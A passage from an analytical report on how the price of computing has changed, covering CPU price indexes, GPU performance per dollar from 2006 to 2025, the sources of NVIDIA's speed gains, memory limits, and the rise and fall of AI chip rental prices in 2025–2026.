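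| Index | 2000–2004 | 2004–2009 | 2009–2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official index | −48% | −26% | −6% |
| Adjusted for SPEC score, first-year prices | −42% | −46% | −42% |
| Adjusted for SPEC score, all prices | −40% | −42% | −27% |
| Adjusted for technical features, first-year prices | −41% | −18% | −14% |

In the preferred index, shown in the second row, prices fell as fast after 2009 as before 2004. This result depends on how the index is built. The other rows show some slowdown when the index includes all prices, and a large one when it adjusts for features such as clock speed and number of cores instead of SPEC scores.

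The 42% annual fall in this index overstates the growth in average computing per dollar. In the later years b was about 2.6, which means that a chip 10% faster than another sold for about 28% more. The price of a given level of performance therefore fell steeply as that level moved from the top of Intel's range to the bottom. The average SPEC score of new desktop chips rose 29% a year from 2004 to 2013, and their average list price at launch fell about 11% a year from 2000 to 2013. Dividing performance by price gives growth of roughly 45% a year (1.29 ÷ 0.89 ≈ 1.45), compared with the 72% that a 42% price fall would imply.

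The economist Kenneth Flamm thinks the slowdown was real. In *Measuring Moore's Law*, Flamm (2020) used Intel's list prices for all its desktop processors from 1996 to 2014 and ran a separate regression for each of 162 pairs of successive price lists. He adjusted for about a dozen features, including clock speed, cores, memory, power and the chip's basic design. His index fell 50% a year between the end of 2001 and April 2004, then 10% a year until January 2006. It fell 35% a year over the next three years, but only 3.5% a year from late 2010 to mid-2014. Prices from online shops from 2001 to 2010 similarly alternated between faster and slower declines.

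Flamm objects to using SPEC scores alone because features affect what a chip costs to make as well as how fast it runs. A regression that omits them may count a change in the mix of features as a change in price. He demonstrated this with ten million invented chips whose true price fell by $10, for which a regression with speed as the only measure of quality estimated a fall of $75. This shows that the bias can be large, but not how large it was for Intel's chips. For evidence on Intel's chips, Flamm cites a study by Sawyer and So, who reproduced the rapid price decline after 2009 and then added chip features to the regression. The estimated decline became much slower, and statistical tests rejected leaving the features out.

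He also doubts that first-year prices represent what most buyers paid, because sales of Intel's processors usually peak after the first year. To check for hidden discounts, he compared list and shop prices for 163 processors and found that the relationship between them did not change after 2006. This suggests that ordinary buyers did face flat prices. The comparison can't rule out secret discounts for companies such as Dell, and the shop data stop in 2010, just before the period in dispute.

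But Flamm's index has its own weakness as a measure of the cost of computing. His regression gives each architecture its own price level, so it does not count a gain that comes with a new architecture as a price cut. If Intel introduces a better design at the old price, the index does not change. It changes only when prices or features change within a design that was on sale in both of the months being compared. Byrne and his co-authors, who did not include architecture, found a related problem. Quality measured by technical features hardly improved after 2004 and followed clock speed closely, while SPEC scores kept rising.

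The two indexes answer different questions, and neither directly measures performance per dollar. Coyle and Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, come closer. They extended Nordhaus's work to 2022 by dividing the prices of processors by their SPEC scores. On average, performance per dollar grew 57% a year from 2000 to 2005, 23% a year from 2005 to 2015 and only 3% a year from 2015 to 2022. (They print base-10 logarithmic rates as percentages, so the "19.5%" in their table for the first period is really a 36% annual fall in cost.)

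Growth was faster on the whole-number tests that keep all of a chip's cores busy, at 80%, 29% and 12% a year, but it slowed just as clearly. The abstract dates the slowdown to the mid-2010s "but not earlier", which does not fit the paper's finding that the rate of decline had already halved after 2005. The official index therefore exaggerated the slowdown, but a large part of it was real even when quality is measured by SPEC scores.

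Flamm's best evidence that technological progress slowed comes from manufacturing. Intel had introduced a new generation of transistors about every two years, but the successor to its 14-nanometre generation of 2014 did not arrive until 2019. Using Intel's cost projections, he calculates that the delay slowed the annual decline in the cost of a transistor from 21% to just under 10%.

But chip prices include the seller's profit as well as the cost of manufacture, and profit margins can rise or fall for years at a time. *Why Are Semiconductor Prices Falling So Fast?* (Aizcorbe, 2002) found that Intel's mark-ups on processors had shrunk substantially, so part of the rapid price decline of the 1990s may have come out of its profits. After 2010, when its main rival, AMD, had become much weaker, Intel set out to raise its margins. In 2006, Aizcorbe, Oliner and Sichel advised caution about inferring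 the pace of technological progress from chip prices "even over moderately long periods".

### The cheapest hardware from 2011 to 2017

By 2017 the cheapest arithmetic came from GPUs, which most of the long series leave out. AI Impacts' *2017 trend in the cost of computing* (2017) estimated that FP32 performance per dollar was growing tenfold every 10 to 16 years, or 15% to 26% a year. The group's figure for the previous quarter-century was tenfold every four years, or 78% a year. The difference mattered because people had often used the older rate to predict when the hardware for human-level AI would become affordable.

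The estimate uses two sets of data, mainly from 2011 to 2017. One combines peak speeds and launch prices from Wikipedia for NVIDIA and AMD GPUs and Intel's Xeon Phi processors. The other comes from Passmark, a company that publishes test results and prices for consumer hardware. AI Impacts collected old copies of Passmark's list of the 50 best-value GPUs and tracked the GPU at the 95th percentile, because the very best scores tended to appear and then disappear, as errors would. Performance per dollar at the 95th percentile doubled every 3.7 years, or grew tenfold in about 12 years.

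Six years is short enough for an error in one price to change the estimated growth rate substantially. If performance per dollar tripled in that time, it grew 20% a year, but a 30% error in the first or last price would change that to 15% or 25%, almost the whole range of the estimate. Passmark's prices also date from the day someone archived the page, so the list may include old models that had become cheap. AI Impacts could not tell where the prices came from. Coyle and Hampton, who used Passmark's prices for ordinary processors, thought they came from Amazon and eBay, where second-hand goods are common.

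The group also acknowledged that any remaining errors were likely to make its answer look plausible, because it had repeatedly obtained unbelievable results and searched for the mistakes behind them.

Growth in computing per dollar was steady from 2011 to 2017. It looks slow only in comparison with the older series, which measured different machines in different units. A series that followed the cheapest hardware of any kind would also have included the gain from switching from ordinary processors to GPUs, which a list of only GPUs leaves out.

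Later evidence nevertheless supports the estimate for FP32. Coyle and Hampton used GPU data from Epoch AI and found growth of about 39% a year from 2006 to 2015 and 21% a year from 2015 to 2022.

FP32 was already becoming the wrong measure for AI. An FP32 series leaves out the roughly tenfold gain from 16-bit units and tensor cores in 2016 and 2017. AI Impacts expected an improvement of that size to take 10 to 16 years.

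## Datasheet evidence: GPU speed and launch prices from 2006 to 2025

Most researchers find that peak speed per dollar grew by 26% to 41% a year for GPUs launched between 2006 and 2025, doubling every two to three years. The highest estimates include one large jump around 2017, when NVIDIA added tensor cores. The study with the best data on AI chips shows that launch prices rose steeply, so speed per dollar grew more slowly than speed.

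### How researchers measure it

Researchers copy each GPU's peak speed from its datasheet, divide it by the launch price, and fit an exponential curve through the results. On a logarithmic scale the curve is a straight line:

ln(FLOP/s per dollar) = a + b × year

A slope b of 0.342, for example, means growth of e^0.342 − 1, or 40.8% a year, and a doubling time of 2.03 years.

Peak speeds are suitable for comparing GPUs from different years because manufacturers all calculate them in much the same way. No set of real AI programs has results for GPUs from both 2007 and 2025.

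Launch prices are less reliable because NVIDIA usually announces no official price for its top datacenter chips, and large customers negotiate their own. Del Sozzo and colleagues call the launch price of such a chip "more of a theoretical economic notion". Epoch AI fills gaps in its price data from news coverage and price archives. The regression also counts every model once, so a card that hardly anyone bought affects the trend as much as the H100.

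### Estimates from 2020 to 2024

In AI Impacts' *2019 recent trends in GPU price per FLOPS* (2020), Asya Bergal tracked the cheapest GPU computing available at each date, in 2019 dollars. She used launch prices from 2007 to early 2020 and, separately, 38,138 shop prices for 352 GPUs from Passmark. She dropped the cheapest 5% of the shop prices because some GPUs sold very cheaply for a short time in tiny numbers.

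FP32 performance per dollar grew tenfold in 12.5 years at launch prices and in 17 years at shop prices. At launch prices, the lowest price per unit of FP32 performance had not fallen since 2017. Bergal offered $20 on Facebook to anyone who found a better deal than the 2017 one, and nobody claimed the money.

Computing power per dollar grew faster for shorter number formats. It took 8 to 10 years to grow tenfold for FP16, and only 4 to 4.5 years for FP16 "fused multiply-add", which multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a third in one step. Tensor cores perform only this operation. Bergal suspected that FP16 was partly catching up as designers gave it more of the chip, and that the underlying technology had advanced more slowly.

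Later authors often take Bergal's results from a comparison by Epoch AI, which lists doubling times of 4.4 years for FP32 and 1.8 years for fused FP16. Bergal's own figures imply 3.8 to 5.1 years for FP32 and 1.2 to 1.5 years for fused FP16, so Epoch AI's doubling time for fused FP16 is too long.

That comparison appears in a 2022 study by Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI. They merged two existing datasets into a list of 470 GPUs from NVIDIA, AMD and Intel, released between 2006 and 2021. One dataset came from the Median Group, which had earlier estimated a doubling time of only 1.5 years. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu found problems in that estimate, which the Median Group then corrected.

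Across all 470 GPUs, FP32 speed per dollar doubled every 2.46 years (95% confidence interval 2.24 to 2.72). For 26 GPUs that researchers had used to train notable AI models, it doubled every 2.07 years, though the interval for this group (1.54 to 3.13 years) includes the general rate. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu also thought that part of the difference came from changes in what AI developers bought. The older GPUs in the group offered average value for their time, while the newest were among the best. That shift would make speed per dollar rise faster in this group than among GPUs in general.

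The best performance per dollar available each month improved more slowly, doubling every 2.95 years. The paper gives about 2.5 years as the best description of the whole period. It found a similar doubling time for FP16, 2.3 years, using data from 91 GPUs. It considers Bergal's much faster result for fused FP16 unreliable because that result rested on nine data points.

Epoch AI's 2023 study covered 47 chips that AI developers commonly used, including Google's TPUs. For the 33 with usable prices, FP32 operations per inflation-adjusted dollar doubled every 2.1 years. The study also found large gains from lower-precision arithmetic, which an FP32 trend leaves out. On the same chip, 16-bit arithmetic on tensor cores was on average about 8 times as fast as ordinary FP32, and 8-bit arithmetic was about 13 times as fast. At the historical pace for FP32, an eightfold gain would have taken seven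 years.

The choice of number format can reverse a ranking. AMD's Radeon RX 7900 XTX, a graphics card for gamers, offered the most FP32 speed per dollar of any chip in the study, but NVIDIA's RTX 4090 offered about ten times as much for 4-bit work.

In 2024 Epoch AI expanded the list to more than 100 chips and estimated that leading AI chops had become 30% more cost-effective each year. Raw speed in a fixed number format had grown by around 20% a year, and tensor cores and shorter formats had added further gains. A later version of Epoch AI's data shows 16-bit speed growing by 36% a year.

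### NVIDIA's datacenter GPUs from 2007 to 2025

Del Sozzo, Fleming, Flamm and Thompson, all at MIT, limited their 2026 study to NVIDIA datacenter GPUs, the kind of chip that dominates AI. They collected data on 102 of these GPUs and found launch prices for 68. They analysed the whole list and also the fastest GPU with a known launch price from each year. The table shows annual growth.

| | All datacenter GPUs | Fastest GPU of each year |
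|---|---|---|
| 16-bit speed | 62.3% | 68.7% |
| FP32 speed | 51.4% | 57.8% |
| Memory size | 23.4% | 29.8% |
| Memory bandwidth | 22.6% | 29.6% |
| Launch price | 14.8% | 22.7% |
| 16-bit speed per dollar | 40.8% | about 38% |
| FP32 speed per dollar | 31.3% | about 29% |

Launch prices doubled every 5.03 years across the whole list and every 3.39 years for the fastest chips. Prices in the dataset range from $1,300 to $55,000. The highest appears to be the B300's, which the researchers had to estimate from the price of an eight-GPU system. The fastest chips gained more speed each year than the others, but their prices rose so much faster that their speed per dollar improved slightly less.

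From 2020 on, the FP32 row uses speeds for 19-bit TF32 instead of true 32-bit arithmetic. Buyers who need all 32 bits have gained much less. In Epoch AI's data, ordinary FP32 speed rose only from 67 trillion FLOP/s on the H100 to about 80 trillion on the B300's generation, while the launch price nearly doubled, so speed per dollar fell for these buyers.

### Why the estimates differ

The table converts the main results to annual growth in peak speed per dollar.

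| Study | Chips | Arithmetic | Dollars | Growth per year | Doubling time, years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts (Bergal) | Cheapest at launch, 2007–2020 | FP32 | Real | 20% | 3.8 |
| AI Impacts (Bergal) | Cheapest in shops, 2011–2020 | FP32 | Real | 15% | 5.1 |
| AI Impacts (Bergal) | Cheapest in shops, 2015–2020 | Fused FP16 | Real | 67% | 1.4 |
| Epoch AI, 2022 | 470 GPUs, 2006–2021 | FP32 | Not stated | 33% | 2.46 |
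| Epoch AI, 2022 | 26 GPUs used for AI | FP32 | Not stated | 40% | 2.07 |
| Epoch AI, 2022 | 57 best-value GPUs | FP32 | Not stated | 26% | 2.95 |
| Epoch AI, 2023 | 33 AI chips, 2010–2023 | FP32 | Real | 39% | 2.1 |
| Epoch AI, 2024 | Leading AI chips | Not stated | Not stated | 30% | 2.6 |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues | 68 NVIDIA datacenter GPUs, 2007–2025 | 16-bit, with tensor cores | Nominal | 41% | 2.0 |
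| Del Sozzo and colleagues | The same | FP32, then TF32 | Nominal | 31% | 2.5 |

The type of arithmetic affects the growth estimate most. Bergal used the same shop prices for her second and third results, and growth rose from 15% to 67% when she switched from FP32 to fused FP16. The periods also differ, but not by enough to explain the gap.

The choice of chips affects the results mainly through price. In the 2022 Epoch AI study, speed doubled every 2.31 years and speed per dollar every 2.46, which implies that the average launch price rose by about 2% a year. Most of those GPUs were gaming cards, and gamers won't pay twice as much every few years. The average launch price of datacenter GPUs rose by 14.8% a year. Because prices rose at such different rates, the studies disagree more about speed than about speed per dollar. Del Sozzo and colleagues put growth in 16-bit speed at 62% a year,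 compared with 36% for Epoch AI, but the two figures for speed per dollar are 41% and 30%. Higher prices offset more than half of the difference in speed growth.

Inflation explains little. US consumer prices rose by about 2.5% a year between 2007 and 2025, so the 41% would be about 44% in constant dollars.

Del Sozzo and his co-authors criticise Epoch AI for giving rarely used chips too much weight and for separating tensor cores from ordinary units, although the two compete for the same space on a chip. They also do not accept a lower estimate of progress by the economists Baily, Byrne and colleagues, who found that the price of a given FP32 speed fell by about 24% a year. This is equivalent to 32% more speed per dollar each year, almost exactly Epoch AI's figure for 2022. The economists' study combined laptop, desktop and datacenter GPUs and left out tensor cores.

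A trend that includes the jump to tensor cores better reflects what AI developers got for their money, but a forecast should leave out that one-time gain.

Without the roughly tenfold jump from 16-bit units and tensor cores, speed per dollar would have grown about 24% a year instead of 41%. Even 24% is probably too high, because a jump near the middle of the period raises the slope of a regression line about one and a half times as much as the same gain spread evenly. Correcting for this lowers the estimate to about 17%.

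A comparison that starts after the jump gives the same answer. Peak 16-bit speed rose from 125 trillion FLOP/s in the V100 of 2017, the first GPU with tensor cores, to 2,250 trillion in the B300 of 2025. It grew 18-fold in eight years, or 44% a year. If launch prices rose at their long-run rate for top chips, 22.7% a year, speed per dollar grew by about 17% a year.

Growth looks even slower in the last few years. At $30,000 for an H100 and $55,000 for a B300, 16-bit speed per dollar rose 24% in three years, or about 7% a year. A user who switched from 8-bit to 4-bit arithmetic when changing chips got almost four times the speed per dollar. Both prices are rough, but an error of 20% in either would not eliminate the difference between these two gains.

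Epoch AI's separate trends may also include some of the jump. In its published data, the H100 has an ordinary 16-bit speed of 1.3 × 10^14 FLOP/s and a tensor-core speed of 9.9 × 10^14. But NVIDIA's B200 and AMD's MI300X have the same figure in both columns, evidently the tensor-core speed. If the 36% trend for 16-bit speed includes those entries, it is somewhat too high for ordinary units.

### Huang's law

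NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has promoted a faster rate of progress, which journalists named Huang's law. The law has no fixed definition. Epoch AI uses the version "25x improvement every 5 years", which is 90% a year. According to The Chip Letter, the columnist Christopher Mims popularised the name in the Wall Street Journal in 2020 with a much weaker claim, that the performance of AI chips more than doubles every two years. In 2024 Huang presented a thousandfold gain in eight years, or about 138% a year.

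Mims's version is true of speed. The 16-bit speed of NVIDIA's GPUs has doubled every 1.43 years, but their speed per dollar has doubled almost exactly every two years, which is about the pace of Moore's law.

The fastest NVIDIA GPUs improve by 68.7% a year, or about 14-fold in five years, even when the trend includes the introduction of tensor cores. The data therefore do not support the version with 25-fold gains.

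Huang's thousandfold gain compares different kinds of arithmetic. It starts with the P100 of 2016 at 19 trillion 16-bit operations a second and ends with the B200 of 2024 at 20,000 trillion 4-bit operations with sparsity. Removing the factor of two for sparsity and a factor of four for the shorter format gives:

20,000 ÷ 2 ÷ 4 = 2,500 trillion

2,500 ÷ 19 ≈ 130

A 130-fold gain in eight years is still 84% a year, but tensor cores arrived during those years, and the B200 contains two large pieces of silicon where the P100 had one. Del Sozzo and colleagues consider the law especially misleading as a forecast because they do not expect number formats to keep getting shorter.

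### Where the speed came from

In *Hardware for Deep Learning*, NVIDIA's chief scientist, Bill Dally (2023), traced a thousandfold increase in GPU speed over a decade, from 3.94 trillion operations a second on the K20X of 2012 to 4,000 trillion on the H100. He divided the increase into four factors. Because the factors multiply, the table gives each one's share on a logarithmic scale.

| Source | Factor | Share of the gain |
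|---|---|---|
| Shorter number formats | 16 | 40% |
| Complex instructions, including tensor cores | 12.5 | 37% |
| Manufacturing process | 2.5 | 13% |
| Sparsity | 2 | 10% |

Merritt's *Heeding Huang's Law*, NVIDIA's written account of the talk, makes clear that the thousandfold figure is for inference, the use of a finished model. The K20X figure is for FP32 and the H100 figure for 8-bit numbers with sparsity. For training in 16-bit arithmetic without sparsity, the H100's 989 trillion FLOP/s is about 250 times the K20X's speed.

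Complex instructions save energy by spreading a fixed cost over more work. Dally's slides put the cost of fetching and decoding one instruction and collecting its inputs at about 30 picojoules, whatever the instruction does. (The figures are for an old 45-nanometre process.) A single 16-bit multiply-add needs only 1.5 picojoules for the arithmetic. The first tensor cores multiplied two 4 by 4 blocks of numbers, which takes 64 multiply-adds, and the arithmetic for such an instruction needs about 110 picojoules. The energy per multiply-add is therefore:

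ordinary instruction: 1.5 + 30 = 31.5 picojoules

tensor-core instruction: (110 + 30) ÷ 64 ≈ 2.2 picojoules

The ratio is about 14, close to the 12.5 that Dally credits to complex instructions.

The share of the speedup credited to shorter number formats depends partly on how it is counted. Going from 32 bits to 8 halves the length twice, and each halving usually doubles a chip's speed, which makes a factor of 4. Dally's factor of 16 fits the energy used by the multiplication itself, which his slides list as 3.1 picojoules for 32-bit whole numbers and 0.2 for 8-bit ones. The trade publication The Next Platform, describing Dally's work, credited precision with a factor of 4 and architecture with a factor of 100, which gives the same total.

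Dally's factor of 2.5 for manufacturing is harder to accept, because the number of transistors on an AI chip grows about 11-fold in ten years at the rate in Epoch AI's 2023 study. Designers needed those transistors to build the large tensor cores that run the clever instructions. Dally credits NVIDIA's designers with a gain that they and the chip factories made together. He also leaves out power, although the H100 draws roughly three times as much as large GPUs did at the start of the decade.

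### How much each source has left

Complex instructions have already delivered most of the energy savings they can. Removing all the remaining overhead would save only about a fifth of the energy a tensor-core instruction uses. NVIDIA can get more speed by building larger tensor cores, but it then has to pay for the extra silicon and power.

Number formats can be halved at most twice more, from 4 bits to 2 and then to 1. A 4-bit floating-point number can take only 15 different values, according to NVIDIA's *Pushing Intelligence to 4-bit*, and a 2-bit number can take four. If each halving doubled speed, as usual, going to single bits would quadruple it, which equals about four years of growth at 41% a year.

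Dally warned that accuracy drops "precipitously" if designers simply switch from 8 bits to 4. NVIDIA's 4-bit format therefore adds an 8-bit scaling factor for every group of 16 numbers, so each number takes 4.5 bits on average. With the same scaling factor, 2-bit numbers would take 2.5 bits each, so switching from 4-bit to 2-bit numbers would reduce the data by 44%, not 50%.

Designers can also reduce rounding error without adding bits by changing which values the bits represent. Dally proposes storing the logarithm of each number. In his 4-bit example, this cuts the largest rounding error from 33% with evenly spaced whole numbers to 9%. Multiplying two numbers stored this way takes only an addition, though adding them becomes harder. Such formats might make 4 bits, or perhaps 3, usable for more kinds of work, but there are still few bits left to remove.

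The current form of sparsity requires at least two zeros in every four consecutive values. Chips that exploited a higher share of zeros could gain more speed, if developers can make models that sparse without losing accuracy. In the study by Del Sozzo and colleagues, counting sparsity raises the growth in 16-bit speed per dollar from 40.8% to 49.7% a year.

NVIDIA has little room left to make single chips larger. The machines that print circuits can expose at most 858 square millimetres at once, according to Epoch AI, and the H100 already covers 814. Larger chips are also more likely to contain defects, so NVIDIA includes spare units. The full H100 design has 18,432 general-purpose FP32 units, but NVIDIA sells it with 16,896 or fewer so that it can use chips with a few faulty ones.

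Most of the gain in 16-bit speed since the H100 came from joining two pieces of silicon in one package. Each of the B300's two pieces is only about 14% faster than the H100's single piece. Adding a third or fourth piece would make a GPU faster, but the extra silicon would also raise its price and power use.

According to the research firm SemiAnalysis, NVIDIA replaced many of the B300's 64-bit units with 4-bit and 6-bit ones, which made it more than 50% faster than a similar B200 in 4-bit arithmetic. By 2025 AMD's best GPU was 63 times as fast as NVIDIA's in 64-bit arithmetic, so NVIDIA has little 64-bit hardware left to replace.

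Dally expects gains from new number formats, more sparsity, and better memory and communication circuits. An experimental NVIDIA chip reached 95.6 trillion operations a second per watt in 4-bit arithmetic, about ten times the H100's figure for 8-bit arithmetic. But it reached that efficiency at 0.46 volts, the bottom of its range, and its slowest clock speed is less than a tenth of its fastest. A GPU that ran so slowly would need far more silicon for the same output.

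Del Sozzo and his co-authors doubt that the trends will continue at their past rates, because so many of the improvements came from sources with diminishing returns. The evidence supports their view for speed in a fixed number format. NVIDIA may still make large gains in 4-bit speed for several years, if developers learn to train more of their models in 4-bit formats.

### Arithmetic outran memory

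Memory has improved much more slowly than arithmetic. Among the fastest NVIDIA GPUs, memory size per dollar grew by 5.8% a year and memory bandwidth (the data memory can deliver each second) by 5.6%.

High-bandwidth memory (HBM), which stacks memory chips beside the processor, had little effect on the growth of bandwidth per dollar. When NVIDIA introduced it in 2016, the bandwidth of its best datacenter GPU more than doubled. But GPUs with HBM also cost more, and across all the datacenter GPUs bandwidth per dollar grew by only 7.8% a year.

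Dividing a chip's peak speed by the rate at which its memory can deliver numbers gives how many operations the chip must do per number fetched to run at that speed.

| GPU and format | Peak speed, trillion FLOP/s | Memory bandwidth, terabytes per second | Operations per number fetched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla C870 (2007), 32-bit | 0.35 | 0.077 | 18 |
| H100 (2022), 16-bit | 989 | 3.3 | 600 |
| B300 (2025), 16-bit | 2,250 | 7.7 | 580 |
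| B300 (2025), 4-bit | 14,000 | 7.7 | 910 |

Multiplying matrices in wider blocks reuses each number more often. The C870 could keep its arithmetic units busy with blocks 18 numbers wide, but the B300 needs blocks nearly 600 wide in 16-bit arithmetic and about 900 wide in 4-bit. The width needed in 16-bit arithmetic stopped growing between the H100 and the B300 because memory bandwidth rose as fast as arithmetic speed. A 4-bit number takes a quarter as long to fetch as a 16-bit one, but this only partly offsets the B300's arithmetic, which is six times as fast in 4-bit.

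Training can use large blocks because it processes many pieces of text at once. When a chip writes a reply for a single user, it can't use large blocks, because it fetches every parameter for each new token and uses it for only one multiplication and one addition. The B300's memory can deliver about 3.9 trillion 16-bit parameters a second, enough for 7.7 trillion FLOP/s, or 0.3% of the peak. Companies raise this share by answering many users at once.

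Memory size affects training more directly. According to Dally's slides, one copy of GPT-4's parameters fills 20 GPUs, and training needs memory for much more than the parameters. Developers therefore have to divide a large model among many chips, which then spend time exchanging data.

At the growth rates for the fastest GPUs, a dollar buys about 24 times as much peak 16-bit arithmetic after ten years, but only 1.7 times as much memory bandwidth.

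## Market evidence: what buyers paid for AI computing from 2023 to 2026

Sales and rental data reflect what buyers paid more closely than launch prices do. They show that AI computing got cheaper until late 2025. Rental prices then rose sharply in 2026, even as better chips went into service.

### Purchases from 2023 to 2025

The estimate of 49% annual growth in performance per dollar comes from Epoch AI's sales-weighted study of 24 chips by NVIDIA, AMD, Google, Amazon, Huawei and Cambricon. For each quarter, the researchers divided all the computing power sold by all the money spent on it:

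performance per dollar = sum of (bit-operations per second × units sold) ÷ sum of (price × units sold)

Computing power per dollar rose from about 5.6 × 10^11 bit-operations per second per dollar in early 2023 to 1.4 × 10^12 at the end of 2025. The table is calculated from the study's quarterly data. Blackwell, the NVIDIA generation after the H100 and H200, includes the GB200 and GB300.

| Quarter | Spending, billion 2025 dollars | Share on H100 and H200 | Share on Blackwell | Performance per dollar (H100 at its 2025 price = 1) |
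|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2023 | 3.8 | 48% | 0% | 0.92 |
| Spring 2024 | 26.9 | 70% | 0% | 0.98 |
| Late 2024 | 38.5 | 51% | 20% | 1.29 |
| Spring 2025 | 42.9 | 14% | 60% | 1.96 |
| Late 2025 | 60.1 | 1% | 79% | 2.32 |

Performance per dollar grew by 6% a year until mid-2024, because most of the money was going to the same chip. It then roughly doubled each year as buyers switched to Blackwell. Buyers can make such a switch only once per chip generation. In the last quarter of 2025, when most of the spending was already going to Blackwell, the average rose by only about 2%.

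Because growth was this uneven, the estimated rate depends on how the trend is calculated. The 49% comes from a line fitted to all twelve quarters. Comparing only the first and last quarters gives about 40% a year, which is still within Epoch AI's 90% interval of 36% to 66%.

Measuring in bit-operations also favours the newest chip. Bit-operations compare number formats fairly only if halving the number of bits exactly doubles a chip's speed, but the GB300 is about six times as fast in 4-bit arithmetic as in 16-bit, instead of four times. Epoch AI puts its performance at roughly 200 times that of NVIDIA's 2016 P100, a ratio that fits only the 4-bit speed. If the GB300 were scored on 16-bit arithmetic, it would offer about a third less computing power per dollar, which would put it below the GB200. Growth between the first and last quarters would then be about 31% a year instead of 40%.

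Another difficulty is that Google and Amazon design chips mainly for their own data centres. Epoch AI counts those chips at what the two companies pay their manufacturing partners, while NVIDIA's prices include its profit. That is one reason Google's TPU v6e scores 5.9 on the table's scale and NVIDIA's GB300 only 2.3. This method has little effect on the growth rate, though. NVIDIA's chips alone improved by about 46% a year between the first and last quarters.

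Buyers' choices also depended on which chips they had access to. NVIDIA designed the H20 to comply with American export rules on sales to China. It offered about a third of the H100's performance per dollar, but Chinese buyers spent more than $4 billion on it in the first quarter of 2025.

The study's prices are its weakest part. It uses one price for each chip for as long as the chip is on sale, except for the H100 and H200, whose price falls from $30,000 in 2023 to $26,000 in 2025. The series would therefore miss price rises on existing chips, and it ends just before many such rises occurred.

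### The reversal in rents

Most buyers of AI computing rent it, either from the largest cloud companies such as Amazon and Microsoft or from "neoclouds", smaller companies that specialise in GPUs. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that the price of renting an H100 on a one-year contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. SemiAnalysis surveys more than 100 providers, buyers and sellers each month and checks their answers against actual transactions.

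Both prices are midpoints. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* puts the middle half of the market at $1.45 to $1.95 in October and $2.00 to $2.70 in March. These ranges do not overlap, so the rise is real even if neither midpoint is exact.

At the 40% utilisation assumed earlier, an H100 performs this much 16-bit arithmetic in an hour:

989 × 10^12 FLOP/s × 0.40 × 3,600 seconds ≈ 1.42 × 10^18 FLOP

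October 2025: 1.42 × 10^18 ÷ $1.70 ≈ 8.4 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar

March 2026: 1.42 × 10^18 ÷ $2.35 ≈ 6.1 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar

After five months, a dollar spent on rental bought 28% less computation. To make up for that, a developer would have needed to raise utilisation from 40% to 55%, a level few training runs reach. The March price was still lower than the $2.70 to $3.40 of early 2023, when a dollar bought about 4.7 × 10^17 FLOP.

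On-demand capacity, which customers can rent by the hour without a contract, had sold out by February. Some customers were renewing H100 contracts at the rates they had agreed two or three years earlier. Before late 2025, most people in the industry expected Blackwell to greatly reduce H100 rents.

Rents kept rising through the summer. Nebius, an Amsterdam neocloud, raised its pay-as-you-go GPU prices by 17% to 21% from 1 October, and its rival CoreWeave said it was signing contracts at higher prices, according to *Nebius hikes AI cloud prices again as demand for computing power soars*, a Reuters story carried by KSL. The exact prices appear in 钛媒体's *GPU租赁最高涨21%，云计算服务提供商Nebius盘前涨超9%*, a Chinese news item on the announcement. The table adds how much 16-bit computation a dollar buys at 40% utilisation.

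| Nebius, on demand | Price per hour before October | Price per hour from October | FLOP per dollar from October |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | $3.85 | $4.50 | 3.2 × 10^17 |
| H200 | $4.50 | $5.40 | 2.6 × 10^17 |
| B300 | $7.85 | $9.50 | 3.4 × 10^17 |

For 16-bit work, the B300 is only about 8% better value than the H100, a chip three years older. A customer who can move from 8-bit to 4-bit arithmetic gets more than three times as much computation per dollar, if utilisation stays the same. (The H200 looks poor here because it has the H100's arithmetic speed and more memory, which this measure ignores.)

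赵 reports in *GPU云服务掀涨价潮* that the same B300 cost about $6.10 an hour before an earlier Nebius price increase in May. At that price, a dollar bought 5.3 × 10^17 FLOP. Price increases therefore cut the computation a dollar bought on the same chip by 36% in five months.

### The first price cuts

The market began to cool in November. SemiAnalysis found that contract prices for the B300 and GB300 fell by 10% that month, the first monthly fall on record for most contract lengths (reported in 凤凰网, *英伟达顶尖GPU价格首次“环比下跌”，需求崩了吗？*, 2026). Parekh's newsletter post *AI* (2026) lists other signs. SpaceX, which rents out part of its large stock of GPUs, cut its price for small Blackwell clusters from about $15 an hour per GPU to between $10 and $12. Anthropic decided not to renew its lease on about 50,000 H200s. Ornn's index of completed rentals showed that the price of the B300 had fallen 24% since mid-October.

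Elon Musk, SpaceX's chief executive, replied that there were now two markets. By his account, rents were still rising steeply for large clusters with fast networks, while the falls were mainly in clusters of fewer than 5,000 GPUs whose users could accept slower connections. SpaceX rents out large clusters, so he has an interest in saying this. But SpaceX was also trying to rent GB300s from others at the time, and as a buyer it would not gain from higher rents.

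His distinction matters for training because a large run needs a cluster with fast connections, and if he is right, such clusters had not become cheaper.

### Why the indexes disagree

In mid-October 2026, an index of completed H100 rentals at neoclouds was $2.74 an hour, while the median of 36 advertised prices was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). Nebius was charging $4.50 an hour for an H100.

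Part of the gap comes from the discounts that large customers negotiate. YipitData's *July 2026* (2026) uses customers' invoices instead, and finds that they paid an average of just under $1.50 per GPU-hour at Microsoft's Azure, though the price was rising quickly. That average may include older and weaker chips, so it can't be compared directly with H100 prices.

Advertised prices also lag behind demand. A provider usually keeps its on-demand price fixed while the number of free machines varies, then changes the price in one jump when too many machines have been rented or idle for too long. SemiAnalysis therefore considers utilisation a better sign of demand in that market than price. When on-demand capacity is sold out, new customers cannot rent at the advertised price.

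SemiAnalysis' one-year contract price for the H100 rose by 38% between October 2025 and March 2026, but its composite index fell from $2.84 to $2.80 and so did not show the start of the shortage. The composite combines the survey behind the contract price with prices from clouds and marketplaces, and gives the largest clouds the most weight.

Contract length also affects price. The one-year price in the SemiAnalysis survey assumes that the customer pays 25% in advance, which reduces the provider's risk and so the price it charges. The longest contracts, of four or five years, go mostly to AI companies that rent tens of thousands of GPUs at once. For much of 2026 these deals took up nearly all new capacity, leaving too few shorter contracts to give reliable prices.

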